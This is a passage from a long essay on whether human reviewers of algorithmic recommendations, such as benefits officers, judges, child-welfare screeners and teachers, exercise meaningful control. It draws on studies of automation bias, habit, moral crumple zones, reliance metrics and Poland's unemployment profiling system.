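An office might therefore expect new staff to view a tool favourably at first, and some of them to turn against it after seeing it make a mistake. But in an older experiment that Logg and colleagues cite, people continued to prefer an expert system's advice after they had seen it err.

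### Professional standing and unexplained scores

A tool can threaten an experienced person's standing by doing what used to require experience. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public on the same forecasts. The professionals relied less on algorithmic advice, which hurt their accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that aversion to algorithms is stronger among people whose forecasts an algorithm might replace, because their participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own.

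Either overconfidence or wounded pride could explain these results. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgment. Online fact-checkers have little professional standing to lose, so the effect does not depend on a threat to that standing.

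Radiologists made a related mistake in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, as an officer might if he and the tool had both used the same wage register.

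Unexplained outputs can also put people off. In the surveys reported in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, a brief account of the data an algorithm uses changed the preferences of a large share of respondents, but at least a third kept a clear preference for the human or the algorithm whatever they read.

Making people more comfortable with a tool does not necessarily help them override it well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but not whether its output was correct. A benefits officer also needs to judge whether the output is correct. A page about how the tool calculates its scores might reassure him, but a note such as "salary taken from the wage register, last updated in March" would show him what to check.

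### Regaining trust

The best-known remedy for aversion is to give people some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. A benefits office could let the officer correct the income figure and run the calculation again, which would also put the dismissal letter to use. But the finding is about use, and people may use an algorithm without trusting it any more than before. Being able to make small adjustments could even lead officers to accept a tool whose large mistakes they cannot correct.

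Further correct recommendations should also restore trust. On the averages that Yang and colleagues measured, roughly two to four correct recommendations make up for one error. At that rate, an officer would quickly regain trust in a tool that is right 19 times out of 20, but only if the officer learns that it was right.

Whether the officer should trust the system again depends on what went wrong. If the office has fixed a programming fault, continued suspicion wastes his time. If employers still report late, he should stay suspicious of the wage register, and a general campaign to rebuild confidence would make him worse at his job. A manager would do better to tell him which cases the fault affected and whether it could happen again.

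### Judges who depart from scores selectively

People can override too often, but they can also override the wrong cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a study by Albright of judges who received risk scores for defendants. After the scores were introduced, the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants grew for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges were more likely to override low and moderate scores when the defendant was Black.

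The first reason can widen the gap even if every judge treats the defendants in his court alike. If the scores favour release and the judges who follow them mostly see white defendants, white defendants benefit more.

The second is more troubling for anyone who regards overrides as a safeguard. A judge who sets aside a low score may have read the whole file and written down a reason. But if he would have followed the score for a white defendant with the same history, his decision depends on the defendant's race. It still responds to the case, as real control requires, but to a feature that doesn't justify a different outcome. The pattern alone doesn't prove this about any particular judge, because defendants with the same score can differ in ways the score leaves out.

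### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues' own study is much more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse. Since August 2016, most cases have come with a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from administrative records. If the model scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

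Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. Workers had therefore seen wrong scores in some cases, though most were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

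The fault was an accidental test of whether the workers had real control, because two families with very different records could have the same score on the screen. The workers tended to notice when this happened.

The hotline workers could do so because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* credits their autonomy, which gave them access to the correct information in the county's systems. The county also did not expect them to follow the score every time, since the score covered only some of the relevant considerations. The benefits officer can also get the correct information, but he has to open the file, whereas the hotline workers heard much of theirs on the telephone.

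The recalculated score is what the model should have shown, which may differ from what the child needed, so nobody can tell from it how many of the overrides were right. But these workers did not repeat the pattern among Albright's judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly widen or narrow racial and socio-economic disparities in the decisions they analysed.

### Harsh marks from a machine

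People may also correct the same mistake differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise each, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always 3 points off, because the work deserved 8 in about half the cases and 2 in the rest. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to read that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the one the work deserved.

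When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were off by about 1.4 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers and regions, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

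The teachers let more of the supposed AI grader's harshness stand than the supposed colleague's, even though they rated the AI less favourably and were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent, and in their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for most of the effect. But they found that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings only after they had marked the work. The evidence for the behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reason behind it.

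Each teacher marked a single exercise, so habit played no part. But if benefits officers react the same way, they will correct a wrong refusal less fully when it comes from a tool than when it comes from a colleague. That would harm the warehouse worker but not applicants who were wrongly granted benefits. Decision-makers do not always accept overly harsh recommendations, however. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research in Maryland, where people had made errors when calculating recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high.

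### Refusing a tool and dismissing its output

Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study saw only the eight facts that the model used, so they had nothing to add and were wrong to abandon it. They also had to choose one forecaster for all ten cases. A benefits officer can follow the tool in one case and override it in the next, and the case file may contain a letter that the tool never processed. Distrust that leads him to read the letter is justified even if the tool is more accurate than he is on average.

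The kind of question also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts, such as next year's sales, where everyone will sometimes be wrong. Most research on automation bias concerns questions whose answers a person could in principle find out, such as whether the warehouse worker still has a salary. An officer who doubts the tool about this can phone her former employer instead of relying on a hunch to overrule the tool's score.

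Scepticism may well make people better at finding errors. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module based on the Greek experiment, summarises a study by Beck and colleagues in which sceptics caught more of an AI's errors. People's attitudes towards AI predicted how many errors they missed better than any demographic characteristic did. But a sceptic could catch every error by rejecting everything.

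Suppose two officers in the illustrative office, Amina and Viktor, learn that the wage register is often out of date. Amina tells her manager that she will no longer use the tool's recommendations on income, and works out each applicant's income from the documents. Viktor changes every refusal marked "income above limit" to a grant without opening the file. Both would grant the warehouse worker's claim.

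If the claimant still had her job, and the file contained last month's payslip instead of a dismissal letter, the tool would again recommend refusal. Amina would find the payslip and refuse the claim, while Viktor would grant it. So only Amina has real control over the decision, although Viktor's reason for doubting the register is as good as hers. If 20 of 100 such recommendations were wrong, Viktor would override all 100 and Amina about 20, so he would seem more independent to anyone judging by the override rate.

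Amina's refusal to use the tool needs its own justification, because she also loses its help in the cases it gets right. She can justify it if she works out income at least as accurately from the documents and has time to do so. Some people refuse for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Among the Greek teachers who wrote down reservations about AI grading, three in four raised moral concerns, mainly that it cannot take account of circumstances such as a pupil's illness. Greater accuracy would not resolve these concerns. A benefits officer could refuse to use a tool in hardship cases for a similar reason, and his refusal would be reasoned as long as he then looked into the hardship himself.

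Viktor grants every application for which the screen shows "income above limit", so the tool's output determines his decisions as completely as it determines Karim's. Although a lawyer might argue that a decision cannot be based solely on a recommendation it contradicts, one question in the ICO's draft is whether the reviewer considered the relevant data, and Viktor considered none of it.

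## Whether a habitual approval can be a real decision

By the end of a week, Karim confirms every recommendation and Viktor changes every refusal marked "income above limit", and neither has to think about it. Both could say that these are still their decisions, since people do many things well without thinking. That argument has some merit, because any experienced reviewer works partly out of habit, and it would be odd if experience alone made a person's involvement meaningless.

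The argument against habitual approval goes like this:

1. A reviewer's involvement is meaningful only if the decision responds to the reasons in the case.
2. A habitual approval responds to a cue, such as a green flag, and not to those reasons.
3. So a reviewer who approves out of habit is not meaningfully involved.

The first premise comes from the idea of guidance control, and the second from the psychology of habit. If both are true, the conclusion follows.

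### Acting out of habit

Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, argues that habitual actions are not like reflexes. This matters because if a habitual click were like a reflex, the officer would not have done anything, let alone decided anything. Pollard defines a habitual action as one that a person repeats, performs without deliberating, and has under control. People can override a habit for a good reason or on a whim, but they can't stop their leg from kicking when a doctor taps the knee. A British driver who leaves the ferry at Calais and stays on the left is therefore still to blame.

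Pollard's later article, *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006), argues that habit can explain why someone put the kettle on or missed a turning. Philosophers more often explain an action by what the person believed and wanted. According to Bermúdez and Felletti's overview of the debate, *Introduction* (2021), Pollard holds that a habit explanation places the act in a pattern, and that such patterns help to make people who they are. Critics reply that some habits, such as nail-biting, do little to define a person.

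Another critic, Asma, imagines a patient who regularly goes to a physiotherapist to have her arm moved up and down. The movement is part of her habit and she can stop it whenever she likes, but the physiotherapist is the one moving her arm. So being able to stop something does not make it one's own action. The benefits officer does press the button, so the click is his own action. He would be more like the patient if each recommendation took effect after a day unless he objected.

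Asma follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. Suppose a manager stops the officer just after a click and asks what he has done. The officer can answer that he confirmed a case. But he might have to look at the screen to find out whether he refused anyone, and he would have to open the file to find out whether that person qualified.

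Bermúdez and Felletti doubt that this test works for every habit. They mention Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba who got off their plane and marched away in perfect formation. The soldiers thought they were hiding who they were, yet they seem to have marched intentionally. The officer's refusal may be intentional in the same way. If so, it is reasonable to ask him to answer for it, but that does not mean he considered whether the warehouse worker qualified.

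### Habits that respond to the case

There is good evidence that people can act out of habit even when they have reason not to. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that habitual responding is a separate process from pursuing a goal, although the two interact. In a cinema experiment by Neal, Wood and colleagues, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more than people with a weak one, even when they disliked the popcorn.

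A habit can also defeat a resolution. Bermúdez and Felletti describe what the philosopher Silver calls habitual weakness, as when someone who is late resolves to hurry but takes as long as usual in the shower. An officer might leave a training course determined to open every file, but notice at lunchtime that he has not opened any.

But not all habits are this rigid. Gilbert Ryle thought all habits were, and called an automatic action a "mere replica of predecessors". Bermúdez and Felletti object that people adjust their reach and grip every time they pick up a coffee cup, without thinking about it. Kalis and Ometto cite work on skilful habits, such as the routines of basketball players, who constantly adapt their movements to the game.

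Peter Railton goes further and argues that people can respond to reasons without deliberating. Someone about to tell a story may sense that the subject makes the listeners uncomfortable and stop without weighing anything up. With other listeners, they would have carried on. Railton thinks years of experience train these quick feelings about a situation.

In Douskos's view, which Bermúdez and Felletti find promising, habit is a tendency to give one practised response in familiar circumstances, while skill is a capacity to respond to varied circumstances in ways that serve one's goals. Skill requires attention, which habit tends to reduce. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) distinguishes the two by what starts the activity, since skilled people control when they begin, whereas something in the environment triggers a habit.

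Douskos's distinction suits the benefits office better than Ferdman's test does. Every case there begins when it appears on a screen, so even Ruth's careful reading would look like a habit under Ferdman's test. The important question for the applicant is whether the reviewer's response varies with what is in the file.

### A radiologist's eye and a clerk's hand

A radiologist scrolling quickly through a chest scan stops at a small shadow. A clerk sees a green flag and clicks "approve". Both have done this thousands of times, and neither deliberates. But the radiologist is responding to the scan itself, and would have scrolled on if the shadow weren't there. The clerk is responding only to the tool's output, so he would still approve if the facts of the case changed and the flag stayed green.

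Natali (2025) explains in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* that doctors acquire their expertise through increasingly difficult cases under supervision. Ferdman summarises a well-known account by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, in which a learner passes through five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Novices mostly follow rules, while experts respond quickly and fluently, with more sensitivity to the context. On this account, people become experts by growing more discerning, which takes more than repeating the same act.

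Feedback is essential to this. A supervisor can tell a trainee radiologist that a shadow is only a blood vessel, and a later biopsy can show that the supervisor was wrong. Ferdman also stresses that a good mentor teaches why a skill is worth having. A colleague may have shown the clerk which buttons to press. Since then, every approval, right or wrong, has led to the next case, so he has practised approving applications but not telling good ones from bad.

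The radiologist can lose her advantage, because an AI suggestion can sway her reading of the image. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced readers. Natali also warns that trainees who always receive an answer from AI may miss the hard cases that would have taught them to judge for themselves.

A benefits officer can learn to spot problems at a glance, somewhat as the radiologist does. Suppose an officer decided claims by hand for ten years, and the tool now lists the documents in each file beside its recommendation. In 30 of the 50 errors, a listed document does not fit the recommendation, such as a dismissal letter next to "income above limit". He looks at each list for five seconds, which takes about 83 minutes for all 1,000 applications, and opens the file whenever something seems wrong. If he recognises every mismatch and resolves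 it correctly, he catches those 30 errors.

Most of his approvals are habitual, but they depend partly on the case, because he would have stopped if there had been a letter on the list. The list looks normal in the other 20 errors, and he does no better than Karim on those. Catching 60 per cent of errors may be good enough for bus passes, but it is a poor standard for decisions about someone's only income.

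The second premise is therefore too broad. When the tool's output is the cue for a habitual approval, the approval fails to respond to the reasons in the case. This narrower premise still counts against Karim, and against the officer by application 640, but not against Ruth, who habitually opens the file and compares it with the rules.

### Deciding once to follow the tool

Karim might challenge the first premise instead. Suppose he tested himself before he started and got 930 of 1,000 applications right without help, while the tool got 950 right, so he decided to confirm whatever it recommended. He would have chosen differently if the tool had got only 900 right, so his policy responds to reasons. He could then say that each click since has carried out that decision.

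Perhaps Karim doesn't need a fresh judgment for every applicant, and some philosophers of habit would sympathise with him. Bermúdez and Felletti summarise Amaya's view that a person can rationally carry out an intention in the usual way without forming a new belief about how to do it. If the habit developed through repeated success, that history supports relying on it again. In *Habitual agency*, Owens (2017) treats acting out of habit as an important exception to the common view that freedom is the capacity to act on one's judgment of what would be best.

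But his record of success has to be real, and a record that counts unopened files as correct proves very little. Karim also compared the tool only with himself working alone. If Ruth corrects 40 of the tool's 50 errors and leaves its correct recommendations as they are, she gets 990 applications right. His policy gets 20 more right than he would unaided, but 40 fewer than she does. An office without the staff to read every file might still reasonably choose it.

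But all of Karim's reasons are about the tool. The warehouse worker's refusal would have been the same whatever her file contained, so nobody considered whether it was right for her. How much this matters depends on why the office wanted a person there:

- **Errors.** The policy leaves all 50 errors in place. That is acceptable only if the office has no better way of reviewing the cases at a reasonable cost.
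- **Responsibility.** Karim can answer for adopting the policy. If the warehouse worker asks why he refused her, he can only point to the recommendation.
- **A hearing.** She knows that her contract has ended, and nobody gives her a chance to explain this before the refusal. Greater accuracy would not change that.
- **Legitimacy.** A state can decide many things by general rule if it publishes the rule and lets people challenge it. Applicants cannot challenge a private policy that they do not know about.

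The office could adopt Karim's policy openly and give applicants the safeguards for solely automated decisions. When Karim adopts it privately, applicants get neither a review nor those safeguards. So the reply may justify automating the decisions, but it does not make Karim's involvement meaningful.

A policy can also require the reviewer to look at the case. An officer could decide once to follow the tool unless the file contains a document more recent than the wage record. With practice, checking the dates would become a habit that would lead him to the warehouse worker's letter.

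### Competence and values

Even if Karim's policy suits the office, it may weaken what Buijsman and colleagues call his domain-specific autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own actions within a particular area of skill or expertise. An officer can lose this capacity in deciding benefit claims while still running the rest of his life as he likes.

One part of this autonomy is skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgments in the area. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study of financial professionals who reported that, as they relied more on decision-support systems, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Such a loss is not always a problem, since a programmer who writes less code by hand may produce better software with an assistant. But an officer who can no longer assess a claim himself cannot correct the tool.

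The other part is having authentic values, ones that are truly a person's own. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. Otherwise the person cannot judge whether the change fits who they are.

They illustrate how people can miss such changes with an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an AI writing assistant biased for or against social media. These participants were more likely to share the assistant's view, both in their posts and when the researchers later asked for their opinion. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, compared with 30 per cent when it did not.

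Opinions about social media differ greatly from an official's sense of duty, and the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. Still, an officer could start out wanting each applicant to get what she is owed and, after a year of confirming recommendations, care mostly about the length of the queue. He might never have chosen that change, but that would not necessarily excuse him. He could in principle notice it, for example by asking himself when he last telephoned an applicant, and people who gradually become callous are not usually blameless.

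### Blame for letting the habit form

The officer was not thinking about the warehouse worker when he refused her. One way to still hold him responsible is to trace the refusal to an earlier choice, as people do with a drunk driver's choice to drink. But a habit may grow out of hundreds of small choices rather than a single obvious one.

Suppose the officer skips file 301 because the telephone rings, and file 302 because skipping the last one did no visible harm. At application 320 he realises that he has not opened a file for some time, and he carries on. He can foresee that some errors will get through, especially if his training covered the tool's error rate. Tracing his responsibility back to that choice then gives a reason to blame him for what happens at application 640. If he never noticed that he had stopped opening files, it is hard to find an earlier choice to blame him for.

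According to Bermúdez and Felletti, Douskos rejects tracing as an explanation of responsibility for habitual actions. He also rejects the rival view that people are responsible because they had the capacity to notice what they missed. Bermúdez and Felletti conclude that philosophers still need a theory of this kind of responsibility.

People still blame one another for habits. In one of Bermúdez and Felletti's examples, someone agrees to drive a neighbour to the airport, takes the usual road to the office out of habit, and makes her miss her flight. She can reasonably hold the driver responsible without working out when the habit formed, because agreeing to drive her included agreeing to pay attention to the route.

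The officer made a similar commitment when he accepted the job. That commitment seems a better basis for blame than tracing, because it requires only that he could have kept it on the day. Pollard's point that people can override their habits supports the view that he could have. But the driver at Calais soon meets oncoming traffic, and the officer gets no such warning, which makes his failure easier to understand and probably less blameworthy.

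### The moral crumple zone

Blaming the officer may also be convenient for everyone else. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which operators were blamed even though they had only limited control over an automated system.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators misread the situation and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters, and the control room was badly designed. News coverage still focused on human error.

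Habit and lost practice play a larger part in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. The manufacturer, Airbus, knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish argues that because the autopilot had disconnected as its certification allowed, only the pilots could appear to have malfunctioned.

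In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her correctly, and the automatic braking that might have stopped the car was disabled. A safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down and had reportedly been streaming a television show. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and when Elish was writing, the driver faced possible criminal charges.

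If the driver chose to watch a show, she deserves blame. Uber can also deserve blame, for relying on her to stay alert in a car that rarely needed her to intervene. Holding one of them responsible does not reduce the other's responsibility.

Elish studies how the press and the public assign blame, not who is legally liable, and she chose cases that illustrate her idea. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The accidents came to light slowly, after months of investigation, and the press blamed the computer. Errors in benefits decisions may also emerge slowly, which could direct attention to the tool. But a tribunal usually sees one refusal at a time, with one officer's name on it.

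### Volume and targets

Whether it is fair to blame the officer depends partly on what he had time to do. Suppose the illustrative office gives him five seven-hour days for 1,000 applications. Each file takes 3 minutes to check, so in those 2,100 minutes he can read at most 700. He reads the first 300 and confirms the rest without reading them, which takes almost no time. When he reads a file with an error, he catches it 80 per cent of the time. On average, he corrects 12 errors and lets 38 through.

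| Errors that get through | Average number | What would have prevented them |
|---|---|---|
| In files 301 to 700, where reading would have caught them | 16 | Reading on in the time he had |
| In files 701 to 1,000, where reading would have caught them | 12 | More time or more staff |
| Errors he would have missed even when reading | 10 | Better data, clearer files or another reviewer |

The warehouse worker's application was number 640, early enough for the reviewer to have time to read it, so he cannot simply blame the target for her refusal. But by application 300 he had used 43 per cent of his time on 30 per cent of the cases, and anyone keeping track of the time would have started to hurry long before it ran out. The office therefore shares responsibility for the 16 errors, as well as for the 12 that he had no time to catch.

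Ferdman would look beyond the individual officer to what she calls "capacity-hostile environments", which give people few opportunities to develop and use basic human capacities, such as weighing reasons or caring about others. She borrows the psychological term "affordances" for the actions that an environment invites. A "confirm" button invites a click far more than a letter two clicks away invites reading. The problem is worst when the environment limits these opportunities in a systematic and lasting way and discourages people from making up for the loss elsewhere.

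Ferdman considers it unrealistic to expect people to resist such an environment through willpower, as if they were "virtuous superheroes". Her main example is AI personal assistants that plan people's days, and she argues philosophically rather than measuring the effect. Her argument still applies quite well to the benefits office. If the tool handles all the routine claims and leaves the officer only the exceptions, he loses the practice that would help him recognise an exception.

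New staff may never have had a careful habit to lose. Bermúdez and Felletti discuss an example from Martens, in which a new police officer notices that colleagues treat white and non-white people differently and starts doing the same without setting out to. Someone who learns the benefits job beside Karim might similarly think the job is to confirm files without opening them. Her refusals couldn't be traced to an earlier lapse, because she did what her colleagues taught her.

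Penalties can influence decisions more than example does. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether American patients who request opioids may be addicted. It can count painkillers a patient bought for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises may be labelled overprescribers, lose their licences and even face prosecution. A doctor who refuses a patient for fear of these penalties has a reason, but one unrelated to the patient's pain. After enough refusals, she may keep refusing without thinking about the reason.

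Ruth works under the same conditions and still reads her files, so an office could fairly object that the screen doesn't force anyone to click. But she could read only 700 of the 1,000 files by the same deadline, so even a perfectly conscientious reviewer would leave 300 applicants without a review.

Ruth could, however, tell her manager about those 300, and the officer could tell his about the 700. Once he has noticed that he is no longer reading, he knows what he is doing when he signs the decisions as reviewed, and habit does not excuse it. If he reports the problem and the office keeps its target, the managers have chosen to send out decisions that nobody considered. They would then have little right to blame him when an applicant turns out to have been right.

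## How to tell whether review works, and what improves it

An excellent reviewer and a harmful one can override the tool equally often, so override rates alone don't show whether review works. A manager who learns that one officer has stopped reading files will probably still look at these rates first to find out how many others have stopped, because the benefits software records them.

### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

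Suppose two reviewers in the illustrative office each decide the same 1,000 applications. The tool gets 50 of them wrong, and each reviewer overrides 40 recommendations.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 96% | 96% |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 30 | 2 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 10 | 38 |
| Tool errors left in place | 20 | 48 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 30 | 86 |
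| Share of right recommendations followed | 940 of 950 (98.9%) | 912 of 950 (96%) |
| Share of wrong recommendations overridden | 30 of 50 (60%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

If nobody reviewed the recommendations, the office would make 50 wrong decisions. Reviewer A cuts that to 30, while Reviewer B raises it to 86.

Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so describing it requires both rates at the bottom of the table. An officer who confirms everything follows all of the right recommendations but overrides none of the wrong ones, while an officer who overrides everything does the opposite. Reviewer B overrides 4 per cent of both the right and the wrong recommendations, which is the result he could expect from overriding every twenty-fifth application without looking at it.

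All errors count equally in these rates. An office that considers a wrong refusal worse than a wrong grant should calculate the rates separately for each type of error, because a reviewer might catch most of the wrong grants and few of the wrong refusals.

### Finding out which recommendations were wrong

The software can supply only the agreement rate. For the other measures in the table, someone has to work out the right answer to each case independently of both the tool and the reviewer.

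Checking overrides is a quick way to start. At 3 minutes a file, a colleague can decide 40 overridden files again in two hours, and would find 30 of Reviewer A's overrides justified but only 2 of Reviewer B's. But this check can't expose Karim, who never overrides anything, and a reviewer who corrects two glaring errors but misses the other 48 would do well on it.

The office therefore also needs a large random sample of confirmed cases. In a sample of 100 confirmed cases per reviewer, about 2 of Reviewer A's and 5 of Reviewer B's would be wrong, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. With 500 cases each, the office would expect to find about 10 errors for Reviewer A and 25 for Reviewer B, but checking the cases would take 25 hours per reviewer.

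*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, criticizes agreement rates on the same grounds. It also describes two finer measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that require a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

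Suppose an officer working alone would get 930 of the 1,000 applications right, including 35 of the 50 that the tool gets wrong. After seeing the recommendations, he keeps his correct answer in 21 of those 35, so his relative self-reliance is 60 per cent. He accepts the tool's correction in 44 of the 55 cases in which only he was wrong, so his relative AI reliance is 80 per cent.

He leaves 29 of the tool's errors in place. In 14 of them he had the right answer but deferred to the tool, and in the other 15 he never had it. Encouraging him to stand by his own judgment might help with the 14, but for the 15 he would need better data or training. The manager could not distinguish the two kinds of error by looking only at his final decisions.

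Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. An office can therefore use these measures but should be wary of relying on the results.

### Time, planted errors and a blind second review

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on people who supervise AI agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest checking whether review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, or fails to grow as the work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether people ask for more information when more is at stake. In the benefits office, a log of the documents the officer opened could track this, and it would show a difference between application 300 and application 640.

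A long review is little proof of a careful one, since Karim answers his email with a case open. People who know they are being timed can also leave a file open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to appraise staff, and that it is subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being informative once people are judged by it.

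Planted errors avoid the problem of finding the right answer, because the office already knows it. If the office slips 20 wrong recommendations into the queue, Reviewer A would catch about 12 and Reviewer B about one. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent, so the manager should collect several months of results before judging an individual. The planted cases also have to resemble real errors. If each showed an income of zero beside the words "income above limit", Joan would catch them all and still refuse the warehouse worker. Past errors found on appeal are better models for the planted cases.

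In a blind second review, another officer decides a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant, including wrong grants that nobody appeals. It takes as much work as the original review, and the second officer may also be wrong. If the wage register is wrong and both officers trust it, they will make the same mistake, so somebody should telephone the employer for part of the sample.

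Managers can use time and document logs, which cover every case, to spot problems early. They can use planted errors to estimate how much a reviewer catches, and blind review to learn what kinds of error the office has been overlooking.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

The Polish government used software to profile unemployed people for years, with little sign that review by the staff who operated it worked. According to GISWatch, job centres used the software between 2014 and 2019 to sort people into profiles that determined what help they could apply for. A member of staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each piece of data from 0 to 8. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2 per cent of people fell into profile I, 65 per cent into profile II and 33 per cent into profile III. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that people in the third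 profile were less likely to get help, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed there.

Staff could change a profile, but HIIG notes that the rules made this difficult, and they seldom did. They relied on the tool without trusting it. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. A manager who saw only how rarely staff overrode the tool might have concluded that they trusted it.

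The tool they relied on was also flawed. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that its data were unreliable, that its designers had misapplied a psychometric model and misconceived its central variable, and that they had adjusted the formula to fit prior assumptions instead of results. Even a clerk who conducted every interview carefully could not have fixed these problems.

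In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue that profiling also deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. Many used administrative law to complain anyway, and the Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court. The main objection was that parliament should have specified in the act itself what data the tool could use. The government then decided to scrap the system. The correction came from outside the job centres, on a point of law unrelated to whether clerks were catching errors.

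### People with AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as reading scans and sorting photographs, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

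People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The loss was 0.27 on tasks where people chose between set options, as the benefits officer does. On tasks where people created content, there was a gain of 0.19, though it was not clearly different from zero.

When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate this. In identifying birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, so the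 AI did better alone.

The benefits tool gets 950 applications right and the officer alone gets 930, so on this pattern his review should make the decisions slightly worse. Reviewer A still gets 970 right. One likely reason is that she opens letters the tool never processed, whereas in the hotel task people and the AI judged the same hotel review. If an office hides the letters two clicks away, its officers are more likely to rely on the same information as the tool, as people did in the hotel task.

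*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger update to the meta-analysis, found that people working with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53 but still fell short of the better performer by 0.35. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the earlier analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the shortfall was disappearing.

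AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The estimated shortfall is based on only 171 of the results, because most experiments had not tested the AI alone. The exact figures may change, but two largely separate bodies of research now agree on the direction of the result. Neither measures whether applicants got a hearing or whether anyone could answer for the decision.

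### Green's demand for proof

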